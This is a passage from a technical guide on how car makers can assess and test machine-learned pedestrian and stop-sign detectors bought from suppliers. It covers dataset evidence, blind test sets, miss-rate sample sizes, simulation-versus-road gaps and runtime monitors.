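| 7. Model verification | Blind test of 473 encounters, at most one miss allowed: one miss | Supplier's own test: 0.85% missed |
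| 9. Code verification | Same encounters on the vehicle's computer: three misses | Weights stored with 8 bits |

The supplier's exclusions include small children and fog, so the vehicle maker has to deal with them elsewhere or narrow the ODD. The original network passes the blind test, but the converted network that will run in the car fails it.

Li and colleagues intended DL-SPICE to grow into an automotive standard, but it is unclear whether it did. Some of them sat on the SAE and ISO committees preparing guidance on AI and planned to contribute there. ISO/PAS 8800, published 21 months later, also covers requirements, datasets, verification and monitoring. Automotive SPICE now covers machine learning too, as UL Solutions describes in *Automotive SPICE® for Machine Learning Engineering*. These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because anyone following the usual steps of training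 a network will produce much the same list. DL-SPICE remains useful for its emphasis on what one company hands to the other.

A supplier's statement that it follows a standard cannot replace this evidence. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) held twelve interviews about vehicle software development and found that companies were not formally applying ISO/PAS 8800, although some individuals knew it. One practitioner said that companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 without doing everything it requires.

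### Dataset statistics and samples

Dataset statistics can reveal a missing condition quickly. If the supplier's table has no recordings at dusk, the buyer knows there is a problem without running a test.

A large dataset can contain little relevant data. In the extract, 12% of 1.2 million frames is 144,000 frames at dusk. If only 2% of those show a pedestrian, and each encounter lasts 30 frames, the detector learned from 96 encounters with pedestrians at dusk. Even with 12% dusk and 10% rain, the data could include no rain at dusk. The buyer should ask for the number of separate encounters under each combination of conditions, and for the definition of each condition, since "dusk" could mean a time of day, a light level or a labeller's impression.

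There is no agreed measure of the variety in a dataset to put in the contract. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and a labelling company in the Swedish car industry. One interviewee asked how to tell whether a dataset has enough variety among children, as well as enough children. The number of encounters with children does not show how varied the children are, but an engineer who looks through the images may notice that they are all school-age and on foot.

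Samples also let the buyer check whether the labels make sense. But the supplier usually picks the samples and has an incentive to pick good ones. The buyer should instead ask for a list of recordings, choose some at random, and check that their images match the statistics.

Even a random sample can miss the important cases. Frames of pedestrians at dusk make up only 0.24% of the invented dataset, so a random sample of 500 images would include about one of them. The buyer would learn far more about the labels that matter for the hazard by drawing all 500 images from those frames.

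Reviewers should compare labels across images as well as checking each bounding box. An interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that hundreds of labellers had read the instructions differently and so had given the same type of object different classes in different images. The interviewee considered this a bigger problem than boxes a few pixels out of place. A buyer could find 50 people pushing bicycles in the images and check whether they all have the same class.

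### Training logs and test results

If a training log shows the loss still falling on the training data but rising on the validation data, the network is probably memorising its examples. A log can also show that the supplier started from somebody else's network, in which case the supplier may know little about the data used to train that network.

A loss curve shows an average, so a smooth one is almost no evidence that the network handles rare road users well. The training log may also describe a different network from the one in the product. To make this checkable, the supplier can record a digital fingerprint of the weights (a short code that changes if the file changes) at the end of training and another after conversion. An assessor can then confirm that the conversion started from the logged network and produced the delivered file. For stronger evidence, the assessor can watch the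 supplier repeat part of the training and compare the results with the log.

Test results from the supplier are more direct evidence of safety, but the supplier chose the test images, the detection threshold and the version of the network. If it used the test set to pick the best of its 14 runs, the reported miss rate is probably too low. Leakage between the training and test data has the same effect.

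The buyer should ask for the results under each condition, the number of encounters behind each figure, the threshold and the images of every miss. It can then repeat a random sample of the tests on the delivered component. If the results match, the supplier has reported those tests accurately, although the test images may still have been too easy.

### Blind test sets

In a blind test, the buyer records and labels its own encounters with pedestrians and keeps them from the supplier, so the supplier cannot train on the images or tune the network to them. The test also uses the buyer's camera, streets and definition of a pedestrian. Unlike the other kinds of evidence, a blind test does not depend on the supplier's honesty or record-keeping, so it deserves the most weight.

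Li and colleagues suggest that the vehicle maker may provide a sample test set with correct answers. This helps the supplier understand the task, but the supplier can also tune the network to it, so the vehicle maker needs a second test set that it doesn't share.

Where the test runs also matters. *Ontology-supported AI Model and Dataset Management* (2026) describes several ways for companies in a supply chain to work together, including one in which users send requests to a service without receiving the model. If the buyer tests a detector through such a service, the supplier receives every test image and could store it. The buyer can avoid this by running the delivered component on its own test bench. If neither company trusts the other, an independent laboratory can hold both the images and the component.

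A blind set loses its value with repeated use. Suppose each version of a detector misses exactly 1% of encounters, just failing the requirement of fewer than 1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing the 473-encounter test by luck. If the supplier submits ten versions whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The contract should limit the number of attempts, fix the pass mark in advance and require the supplier to freeze each version before the test. The buyer also has to replace any encounters it hands over for retraining.

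Passing the test does not show why the detector works or how it will behave in conditions the buyer forgot to record. The buyer's labels can also be wrong, so someone should review them, especially for encounters the detector missed. Dataset statistics can help the buyer decide what to test. If they show few wheelchair users, for instance, the buyer can add wheelchair users to the blind set.

### Why suppliers withhold information

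Carmakers are used to having limited access to suppliers' work. One interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that they could normally see a supplier's development details only at joint on-site reviews, "because it's IP basically". *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar remark from an engineer working on automated driving, who had to treat a model as a black box because the supplier did not want to explain it. The engineer could not tell whether an error came from classification, planning or execution.

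Suppliers have understandable reasons for secrecy. In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), employees of automated-driving companies explained that competitors and others could learn from their safety data how a company defines safety, how it built its machine-learning systems, where its vehicles are most likely to fail and where liability might pass from one party to another. For example, one team treated a person lying on the ground as a key sign of a certain kind of dangerous event, and even a plain table of dataset categories could reveal that idea.

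Some suppliers have even more to lose. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports interviews with companies that sell AI to the US defence department. Many said that in AI the product is the intellectual property, so granting rights to it could be "existential". Defence contracts differ from car contracts, but a start-up whose only asset is a pedestrian detector would have the same worry.

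Suppliers may not know how to measure quality either. One told Heyn and colleagues that carmakers were pressing for better-defined quality metrics, but that it also found them hard to devise. In that case, stronger contract terms will not help, and the two companies have to work out the metrics together.

The car industry already has a compromise for confidential documents. The German carmakers' association VDA has a template for dividing cybersecurity work that marks several documents as "short as deliverable and full at location", meaning that the supplier hands over a summary and lets the customer read the rest at the supplier's premises. The same arrangement could work for training logs, labelling instructions and random samples of images.

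Reading documents on site leaves the buyer with little to show an assessor later. A carmaker's employee told Heyn and colleagues that believing the supplier is not enough, because the company must prove its own due diligence and collect enough information in case of a lawsuit. The visiting engineers should keep their own record of which files they opened, the files' fingerprints, how they chose the samples and what errors they found. The contract must let them use that record in the safety case.

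### Data that the supplier bought

The supplier may be unable to answer questions about its data because another company recorded or labelled it. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people from carmakers, suppliers, labelling firms and research institutes about labelling instructions. Teams changed the instructions during labelling, sometimes without updating the documents. Some instructions left unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Outsourcing to save money weakened oversight, and one participant said that correcting the resulting errors cost three times as much as labelling the data properly at the start.

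A supplier that uses a labelling firm can report an accurate count of labels without knowing what the labels mean. The buyer needs the firm's labelling instructions, the dates on which they changed, and the reviewers' corrections. Since ISO 26262 also applies its rules on interface agreements to subcontractors, the buyer can require the supplier to obtain the same documents and inspection rights from the labelling firm. This is much easier before the supplier orders the data.

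Customers can also borrow terms from general AI contracts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends audit rights, warranties about where training data came from, and a record of vendor checks that the customer updates whenever the model version changes. A warranty lets the customer claim compensation if the supplier's statement was false. It provides little evidence about whether the detector will recognise a pedestrian at dusk, so the safety case still needs a sample of the labels or a blind test.

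### Statistics that do not fit the buyer's ODD

Accurate test results can mislead if the supplier's test conditions differ from the buyer's operating conditions. In the invented extract, the supplier's test gave an overall miss rate of 0.85%. Suppose the detector missed 0.5% of encounters by day and 4% at dusk, and that 90% of the encounters were by day. A robotaxi service that meets 60% of its pedestrians at dusk and the rest by day should expect to miss 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 4%, or 2.6%. The buyer can do this calculation only if the supplier gives separate results for day and dusk. It also has to assume that dusk in the supplier's cities is similar to dusk in its own.

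Requirements are often too vague to prevent such a mismatch. An engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues quoted a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what it meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. If the buyer supplies a table of its own ODD with the expected share of encounters in each condition, the supplier can compare its data with that table.

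The ODD itself may change during the project. Participants in the study of perception software described finding the ODD's limits step by step, as tests exposed situations the system could not handle. Heyn and colleagues therefore recommend a partnership in which the companies revise the data specification together, rather than the conventional approach of writing a complete specification and choosing a supplier to meet it. At a workshop where participants voted on the issues in such collaborations, transparency received 20% of the 46 votes and contracts received 7%. With so few votes, the ranking is rough. A partnership still needs a contract that states who pays for new recordings when the ODD changes.

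### Buyers with little bargaining power

One carmaker in the same study chose a supplier for its willingness to talk and adapt, rather than a cheaper or perhaps more accurate one. A company that wants only a few hundred detectors has less choice, and the supplier may reasonably refuse to prepare documents or host an inspection for such a small order.

Small companies may also not know what to ask for. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 developers who build on other people's trained models and surveyed 86. The developers, who came from many industries, were generally well aware of safety problems, but their checks when selecting a model were often inadequate. Poor documentation and a lack of concrete guidance made checking harder.

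A shared template helps small buyers because a supplier that has completed DL-SPICE for one large customer can give much of the same material to others with little extra work. Several small buyers can also split the cost of an independent assessor who inspects the supplier once and reports to all of them. The findings about data and labels apply to every buyer who receives the same version of the component, but each buyer must still compare them with its own ODD. A small buyer should request this evidence before signing, while it can still choose another supplier. If the supplier will share nothing about the training, the buyer can at least make payment conditional on a blind test, which takes the supplier little work and reveals none of its data.

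## Setting requirements for a finished component and testing it

A buyer can set requirements for a detector and test whether it meets them without knowing anything about how the supplier trained it. This work needs only the component's outputs and the vehicle, so a developer can do it in all four positions. For a finished component, it may produce the only evidence the developer has.

Hawkins's guide for BSI goes through the steps for a component that finds stop signs in camera images. If the component misses a sign, the car may drive into a junction without stopping. If it reports a sign that does not exist, the car may brake for no reason and be hit from behind. The team in the guide trains its own component, but a buyer can reuse its requirements and most of its tests.

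### How many stop signs the car may miss

Hawkins starts from a limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which has to come from the vehicle-level safety analysis. He gives no figure, so a developer needs a way to calculate one.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* provides a method. It describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The BMW team takes the rate at which human drivers injure people in the same conditions and requires the system to do better by a chosen margin. It then gives each hazardous scenario a share of the permitted injuries. For a scenario that calls for a brief reaction:

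injury rate = scenario rate × chance of no proper reaction × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

The team estimates the other terms and solves for the probability that the system fails to react properly. In an illustrative example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, a failure to react properly always causes a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the limit for this scenario is one fatal accident per billion hours, the system may fail to react properly in at most one of every two million encounters.

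The same method works for stop signs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer permits one severe injury per 100 million miles from missed signs, that one missed sign in 100 leads to a collision, and that one such collision in 50 causes a severe injury. The car may then miss one sign every 20,000 miles, or 0.05 per 1,000 miles. If it passes 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles, it may miss one in 10,000.

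That limit applies to the whole car, and the developer can divide it among components. If the car has a map that lacks one stop sign in 50, and the map and the camera fail independently, the camera component may miss one sign in 200. But temporary signs at roadworks are often missing from maps, and they may also stand behind machinery where a camera cannot see them well. If 1% of signs are temporary, the map lacks all of them and the camera misses 5% of them, the car misses one sign in 2,000 for this reason alone, which is five times the limit of one in 10,000.

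Another example in the BMW paper shows both the benefit and the risk of dividing a target. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Estimating each miss rate as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2) gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching that estimate by testing the combined system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

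Suppose that heavy spray, present in 1% of encounters, raises every sensor's miss rate to 10%. At least two sensors then miss the pedestrian in 2.8% of those encounters, which adds 28 failures per 100,000 encounters, about 25 times the original estimate. The spray adds only 0.1 percentage points to each sensor's overall miss rate, so testing the sensors separately would hardly reveal it.

BMW looks for causes that could make its three detectors fail together, and it trains the detectors on independent datasets. A company that buys three finished detectors cannot confirm that the suppliers used different data, so it should run all three on the same encounters and count how often two miss in the same one.

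### From missed signs to requirements on frames

The stop-sign component processes one camera frame at a time, so its requirements have to refer to frames. The software that decides when to stop gets many frames of each sign, and the system architect specifies how many detections it needs. The architect also has to work out how far away the component must recognise a sign, from the car's top speed and its worst braking performance. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

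- The component correctly detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- It stays within a limit on false detections.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A buyer should recalculate these figures for its own vehicle. At 60 km/h, a car with a half-second delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s² needs about 55 metres to stop. Recognition at 80 metres leaves 25 metres to spare, which the car covers in about 15 frames at ten frames a second. At 80 km/h, braking alone takes 82 metres, so the component would need a longer recognition range.

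A requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames also doesn't specify how the misses are spread. One component might miss every twentieth frame of each sign. If the car needs three detections in 15 frames, it will stop practically every time. Another component might detect 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detect the twentieth, perhaps because the paint on that sign has faded. It also detects signs in 95% of frames, but the car runs 25 stop signs per 1,000 miles. The buyer should therefore also require the component to detect at least 199 out of every 200 signs three times before the car has to start braking.

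### The ambiguous limit on false detections

Hawkins writes that, where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this would allow a component to report a nonexistent sign in 98% of frames, because it forbids only a probability of false detection above 99%.

The requirement probably means that the component should correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. Paterson and colleagues' version of the same example supports this reading because it allows false detections in fewer than 1% of frames. But a supplier could take "probability" to mean the component's confidence score. The component could then report any number of nonexistent signs with scores of 98% and still meet the requirement, and a buyer could not test the requirement on a component that outputs no scores.

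A clearer requirement would be: "In frames with no stop sign on the planned path, the component shall report one in fewer than 1% of frames, at the detection threshold used in the vehicle." The buyer should also limit false stops per mile, because the effect of false detections depends on how they are distributed. Software that waits for several detections before stopping can ignore scattered false ones, but if they all come from one advertising board, the car stops in front of it.

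The position requirement does not specify how many detections must meet it or at what distance. It would be hard to meet with a single image at 80 metres, where a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels shows a 75 cm sign about 19 pixels wide. If the component judges distance by the sign's apparent size, a box one pixel too wide puts the sign 4 metres too close. At 20 metres, the same error shifts the sign by only about 26 cm. The buyer could apply the 1.2-metre limit only at short range, or take the position from lidar or a map.

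In the guide, the team then combines the three requirements into one, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This score summarises the trade-off between missed and false detections across all confidence thresholds, and counts a detection as correct if its box sufficiently overlaps the labelled box. Hawkins warns that the team must show that meeting the mAP target also satisfies the original requirements. For example, a component that finds the sign in 90% of frames with no false detections scores 0.90 but fails the 95% requirement. Calculating mAP also requires confidence scores, so a buyer does better to test the original requirements directly.

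### Defining the input space

Before testing, the developer must define the component's input space. Hawkins calls the outside conditions the semantic part of this space and describes them using the structure of ISO 34503, a standard for specifying ODDs. The syntactic part consists of the technical properties of the data. The buyer can write the semantic part from its own ODD but needs the supplier's interface specification for the syntactic part. A component made for one camera may accept images from another and perform worse on them without reporting an error.

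Ordinary words are too vague for the semantic part. In *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems*, Paardekooper and Borth (2024) describe a gap between the symbolic terms engineers use to specify an ODD and the statistical level at which learned components work. They propose bridging it partly with a probabilistic model of the ODD, but only outline the method.

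Hawkins's robustness conditions list rain as "none", "low", "med" or "high", without units, so two testers could put the same shower in different classes. A buyer should define rain in millimetres per hour, fog as visibility in metres and darkness in lux. BMW's example compares no rain with 3 mm/h. The buyer should also estimate how often each condition occurs, which it will need to know to interpret the test results.

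A list of conditions covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Tests written from the input space address the known ones, but finding the unknown ones takes a search through simulated scenarios or a great deal of driving.

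### Building the test set

Hawkins sets five requirements for the training data in his example. A buyer of a finished component cannot impose them, but can adapt them to its own test set.

| Subject | What the team in the guide does | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Uses images from a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance | Record with the vehicle's own camera in its final position |
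| Relevance | Collects images in Germany and removes signs not found on UK roads | Record on the roads in its ODD |
| Labels | Trains labellers to box the whole sign, even if part is hidden | Follow the same rule and check a sample |
| Balance | Evens out the number of images of each sign | Choose the numbers according to risk |
| Completeness | Adds artificial rain, fog and glare where combinations are scarce | Stage or wait for real examples where possible |

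Removing German signs from the training images leaves other differences between German and British streets. Germans drive on the right, so most of their stop signs are on the right, while British ones are usually on the left. A component trained on about 52,000 German images may handle this difference, but only a test on British roads will show whether it does.

For verification, Hawkins recommends that people outside the development team create the data and include extra images at the extremes of each condition, as well as combinations that human drivers or earlier automated vehicles found difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. He wants the component to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The fog test does not show whether it does, because the test's limit of 0.5 is only a setting on an image filter. To find out, the buyer would have to convert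 that setting into metres of visibility and show the same images to drivers.

### Guarding against overlap with unknown training data

A buyer without the training set cannot check whether it contains the test images, so the buyer needs test recordings that the supplier could not have used for training.

The simplest way to keep test images out of the training set is to record them after the supplier has frozen the component. The training set may still include the same places, so the buyer should also test in districts where neither the supplier nor any public dataset is known to have recorded, and on signs put up since the freeze. For developers inside the buyer's own company, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends restricting access to validation data so that it cannot influence their work even indirectly.

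Paired tests can show whether a component relies on familiar surroundings. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulation benchmark for driving systems, pairs each changed route with a familiar one at the same location and with identical traffic, so any drop in performance comes from the change. A buyer could run a similar test on a closed road by covering the stop sign at a junction that appears in public datasets, then setting up a portable stop sign where none has stood before. If the component reports the covered sign, it has learned to recognise the junction. If it misses the portable one, it may depend on the usual setting of a stop sign.

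Comparing results on old and new images gives weaker evidence of overlap between the training and test data. Suppose the component misses 1 of 500 signs in a public dataset and 15 of 500 in the buyer's recordings. Overlap between the training data and the public dataset could explain the gap, but so could a different camera or dirtier signs. Whatever the cause, the buyer should use the result from its own recordings.

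### How many signs to test

The calculation that gave 299 encounters for a miss rate of 1% works for any rate p. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a test needs n independent trials without a miss, where:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 |

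For a small miss rate p, the required number of signs n is about 3/p. A car that relied on the camera alone would have to pass almost 30,000 signs without a miss, which takes about 60,000 miles at 500 signs per 1,000 miles. With the map as an independent backup, the camera has to pass 598 signs without a miss, which takes about 1,200 miles. The map and the assumption that the two fail independently must then be tested too.

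The same rule applies to false stops, with miles in place of trials. Showing that they occur less than once per 10,000 miles requires about 30,000 miles of driving without one.

BMW's formula gives lower numbers because it estimates an average instead of an upper limit. After 598 signs without a miss, the formula gives a miss rate of 1/600, or 0.17%, while the 95% upper limit is 0.5%. For its target of one failure in two million encounters, the BMW team calculates that about two million trials without a failure would be enough, but showing with 95% confidence that the component meets the target would take about six million. A contract should therefore state which calculation the parties will use.

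A trial here means one approach to one sign, not one frame, because frames of the same sign are not independent. If a branch hides the sign in one frame, it probably hides it in the next, and the light, the dirt on the lens and the faded paint stay the same too.

Suppose a component is tested on 50 frames of each of 100 signs and detects the sign in every frame. Treating the 5,000 frames as independent trials would put the miss rate below 0.06%, while treating each sign as one trial gives a limit of 3%. Partial dependence can be corrected for by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per sign and ρ measures how closely results from frames of the same sign agree, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.8, the 5,000 frames are equivalent to about 124 independent ones. But ρ can't be estimated from a test without misses, so it is safer to count signs.

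The same problem arises when a test car approaches one sign repeatedly. If it passes a sign outside its depot 598 times, it has tested the component on only one sign.

### Weak groups behind a good average

Suppose a component misses 18 of 6,000 signs, or 0.3%. That meets the limit of one in 200, even with 95% confidence. The results for two groups of signs look very different:

| Group | Approaches | Missed | Miss rate |
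|---|---|---|---|
| All other signs | 5,850 | 6 | 0.1% |
| Partly hidden, in low light | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Total | 6,000 | 18 | 0.3% |

The weak group matters more than its small share suggests because a fleet passes the same places repeatedly. If robotaxis pass one partly hidden sign 100 times every evening, they will miss it about eight of those times.

Testing each group separately takes many more signs. With 20 groups and the same limit for each, the buyer needs 20 × 598, or 11,960, signs without a miss. The buyer can accept a looser limit for a rare group if the rest of the car reduces the danger, for example by approaching every junction slowly after dark. If a group has only 20 approaches and no misses, the buyer can conclude only that its miss rate is below 14%.

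Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a sound component takes 20 independent tests, one per group, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look weak. Before rejecting the component, the buyer should record new examples of any suspicious group and test the component on them.

Test sets with extra difficult cases overstate the miss rate expected on the road. If half of the test signs were partly hidden in low light, the component above would miss about 4% of all test signs. Such signs make up only 2.5% of those on the road, so weighting each group's miss rate by its share in the ODD gives an overall rate of 0.3%. The test report should include both the group results and the weighted average.

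### Searching for failures in simulation

A random sample measures how often a component fails but may never include its worst situations. Search-based testing looks for them deliberately. A program generates scenarios, runs them in a simulator and scores how close each one comes to an accident. It then combines and alters the most dangerous scenarios, runs the new ones and repeats the process until time runs out. The program only needs to observe the system's behaviour, so it can test a finished component.

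Detailed simulators render camera or lidar data and model the vehicle's physics, but they are slow. Simple ones are faster but skip the sensors, giving the driving software each object's position directly. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the two in *SimFusion*. They trained a classifier to predict whether both simulators would produce the same test result for a scenario. If agreement seemed likely, they ran the scenario in the simple simulator; otherwise, they used the detailed one.

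The tests used two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles. In one of the three scenarios, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, and the search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts walking. In three hours, the combined method found an average of 247 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, compared with 76 for a search that used only the detailed simulator. Over all three scenarios, it found 2.1 times as many. It also found more kinds of failure. In the pedestrian scenario, it covered 94% of the groups of similar failures, compared with 60% for the search that used only the detailed simulator.

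Those comparisons leave out the time needed to train the classifier. Collecting its training data took 7.4 hours for one of the driving systems. Spreading that time over six searches raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, which is still less than the 99 seconds a competing method took.

The comparison of the simulators matters more to a buyer than the speed. The simple and detailed simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, mostly because both reported a pass. The simple simulator caught only 11.3% and 25.4% of the failures in the detailed one. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one. Two simulators can therefore agree on most scenarios even when the simple one misses most of the failures. The simple simulators also cannot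 test a pedestrian or stop-sign detector, because they bypass perception.

Search results also don't measure how often a failure will happen on the road. About 60% of the pedestrian scenarios that the combined method tried ended in failure, because the search concentrated on dangerous ones. The buyer can use the failures to find weak conditions, estimate how common those conditions are in its ODD, and then measure the miss rate under those conditions with a separate sample. A search that finds no failures doesn't rule them out, because a different search method, set of variables or simulator might reveal some.

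### How well simulation predicts the road

A simulator can give false confidence, when the system passes in simulation but fails on the road, or a false alarm, when the system fails only in simulation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports both in tests with a small-scale car on indoor tracks.

They ran matching tests in four ways: in pure simulation; with the real car driving on simulated sensor data; in mixed reality, where software adds virtual objects to real sensor data; and with nothing simulated. One of the two driving systems was modular and detected obstacles with lidar and a conventional algorithm. The other was an end-to-end network that steered from camera images. The table gives the runs that ended in a crash or off the track.

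| System and track | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator's failure counts were wrong in all three rows, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so a developer could not correct for the error with a safety margin. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts each time. When the team gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, which suggests that perception caused the mismatch. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far at a given throttle setting, but this mattered less.

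There were few runs, and an indoor model car does not encounter rain, traffic or low sun. The result still fits what engineers report from full-size vehicles. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that practitioners from several companies said a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, and that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce.

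Research on the gap between simulation and reality offers little help in deciding how far to trust a given simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies. Most tried to make simulation more realistic, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 61 combined measures from at least two of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Making a simulated image more realistic may not change whether the car brakes, and a small timing error can change the test result if the car has barely enough room to stop.

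The reviewers call for running matching tests in simulation and physically, and counting all the cases where the two results agree and disagree. A buyer can do this on a modest scale by reproducing 200 real approaches to stop signs in its simulator and listing the signs that the component missed only on the road, only in simulation, or in both. If the component missed 12 signs on the road and the simulator reproduced 6 of those misses, the simulator is useful for finding problems but cannot support a claim that none remain.

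### Testing in the vehicle

Tests in the vehicle cover what a test bench leaves out, including the windscreen, camera mounting, in-vehicle computer and timing. If the component delivers its result 0.3 seconds late, a car at 60 km/h travels another 5 metres before it starts to brake.

Physical tests are slow, so they should be planned well. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* compares two plans for finding which conditions affect the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle partly blocking the lane. The example uses generated data, so the right answer is known. The first plan changes one condition at a time and takes 100 runs. It misses the effect of the other vehicle's angle, because the angle matters only at high speed and the plan varies it only at low speed. The second plan tests all 16 combinations of four conditions six times each, for a total of 96 runs. It finds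 the effect and gives estimates with about a third less uncertainty.

A buyer could use the same plan for stop signs, with high and low values for speed, rain, glare and how much of the sign is hidden. Ninety-six approaches without a miss would only show that the miss rate is below about 3%. But if the testers record the distance at which the component first recognises each sign, every run provides information, even when the car stops correctly. A drop from 75 metres to 58 in rain and glare would be a warning, because the car needs 55 metres to stop from 60 km/h.

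The BMW team also records the raw sensor data on the test track so it can run new software versions on recordings of earlier drives. This works for a stop-sign component that accepts image files. If the detector is sealed inside a camera that can't take image files, the buyer has to repeat the drives for every new version or show the recordings on a screen in front of the lens, which adds the screen's limits on brightness and resolution to the test.

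If a finished component fails its tests, the buyer has to change what the vehicle requires of it. The buyer can lower the vehicle's speed near junctions, rely more on the map or stop the service in fog, and then has to recalculate the permitted misses with the new figures. If no affordable combination of these changes meets the injury target, the buyer has to reject the component.

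## Monitors, redundancy and fallback in the running vehicle

A developer that decides to slow its cars in fog needs each car to detect fog as it drives. More generally, a buyer who cannot retrain a detector can add hardware and software around it that catch some of its errors or limit the harm they do, because much of this equipment needs only the detector's inputs and outputs.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the British consultancy Adelard, divide monitoring among an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, and add recovery actions to follow an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists five things monitors have to cover, though no single monitor covers them all: the sensor data, the context, the flow of data, the model's timing and its results.

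### Input checks

An input check tests whether the data reaching a component meet its supplier's specification. For a camera, the software first compares each image's time stamp with the clock to detect late or frozen images. It then checks the resolution and measures brightness and sharpness. A patch of pixels that stays the same for several seconds while the car is moving suggests dirt on the lens. Last, the software compares the conditions with the supplier's stated limits, such as a minimum of 1 lux. The car can ignore one bad image, but after several in a row it has to treat the camera as unavailable.

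The developer needs the images and the supplier's interface specification for this. A sealed camera may output only detections, in which case a separate light sensor, rain sensor or second camera has to do part of the job.

An input check is one of the easier monitors to validate, because engineers can test it by covering the lens or delaying the images. But a sharp, well-exposed image of a pedestrian in a dark coat passes every input check, even if the detector misses the pedestrian. Mohseni and colleagues explain that monitors for ordinary software use rules to catch hardware errors and crashes, and that predicting a network's mistakes is a different kind of problem.

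### Unfamiliar inputs and missed objects

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, has published objectives for autonomous systems, which it does not yet regard as proven through use. One is that a system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with those in its training. An out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs, is meant to help with this. In one common version, engineers run the training images through a network and store each image's features, a list of numbers that the network computes. On the road, the detector measures the distance between a new image's features and the nearest stored ones, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

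This form of the monitor needs the training data and the network's internal values. A buyer who has neither can compute the features with an open vision network and compare them with features from its own test recordings. An alarm then means that the image is unlike those recordings, even though the network may have been trained on similar images. This warning may be more useful for a safety case that rests on the buyer's tests.

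However, networks also make many mistakes on familiar inputs. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) report that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, found 64.3% of the people in a collection of everyday photographs. They then used three detectors of unfamiliar inputs to reject doubtful photographs, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. YOLOv8 still found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the remaining photographs.

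The team's own monitor learns from the detector's mistakes instead. It converts YOLOv8's internal features and those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, into two lists of 64 numbers each. A wide angle between the lists predicts that YOLOv8 has missed somebody. With this monitor, the share of people found among the accepted photographs rose to 84.5%. In bad weather it rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six unfamiliar kinds of image, including bad weather, cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. (The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images as well, which its own results contradict.)

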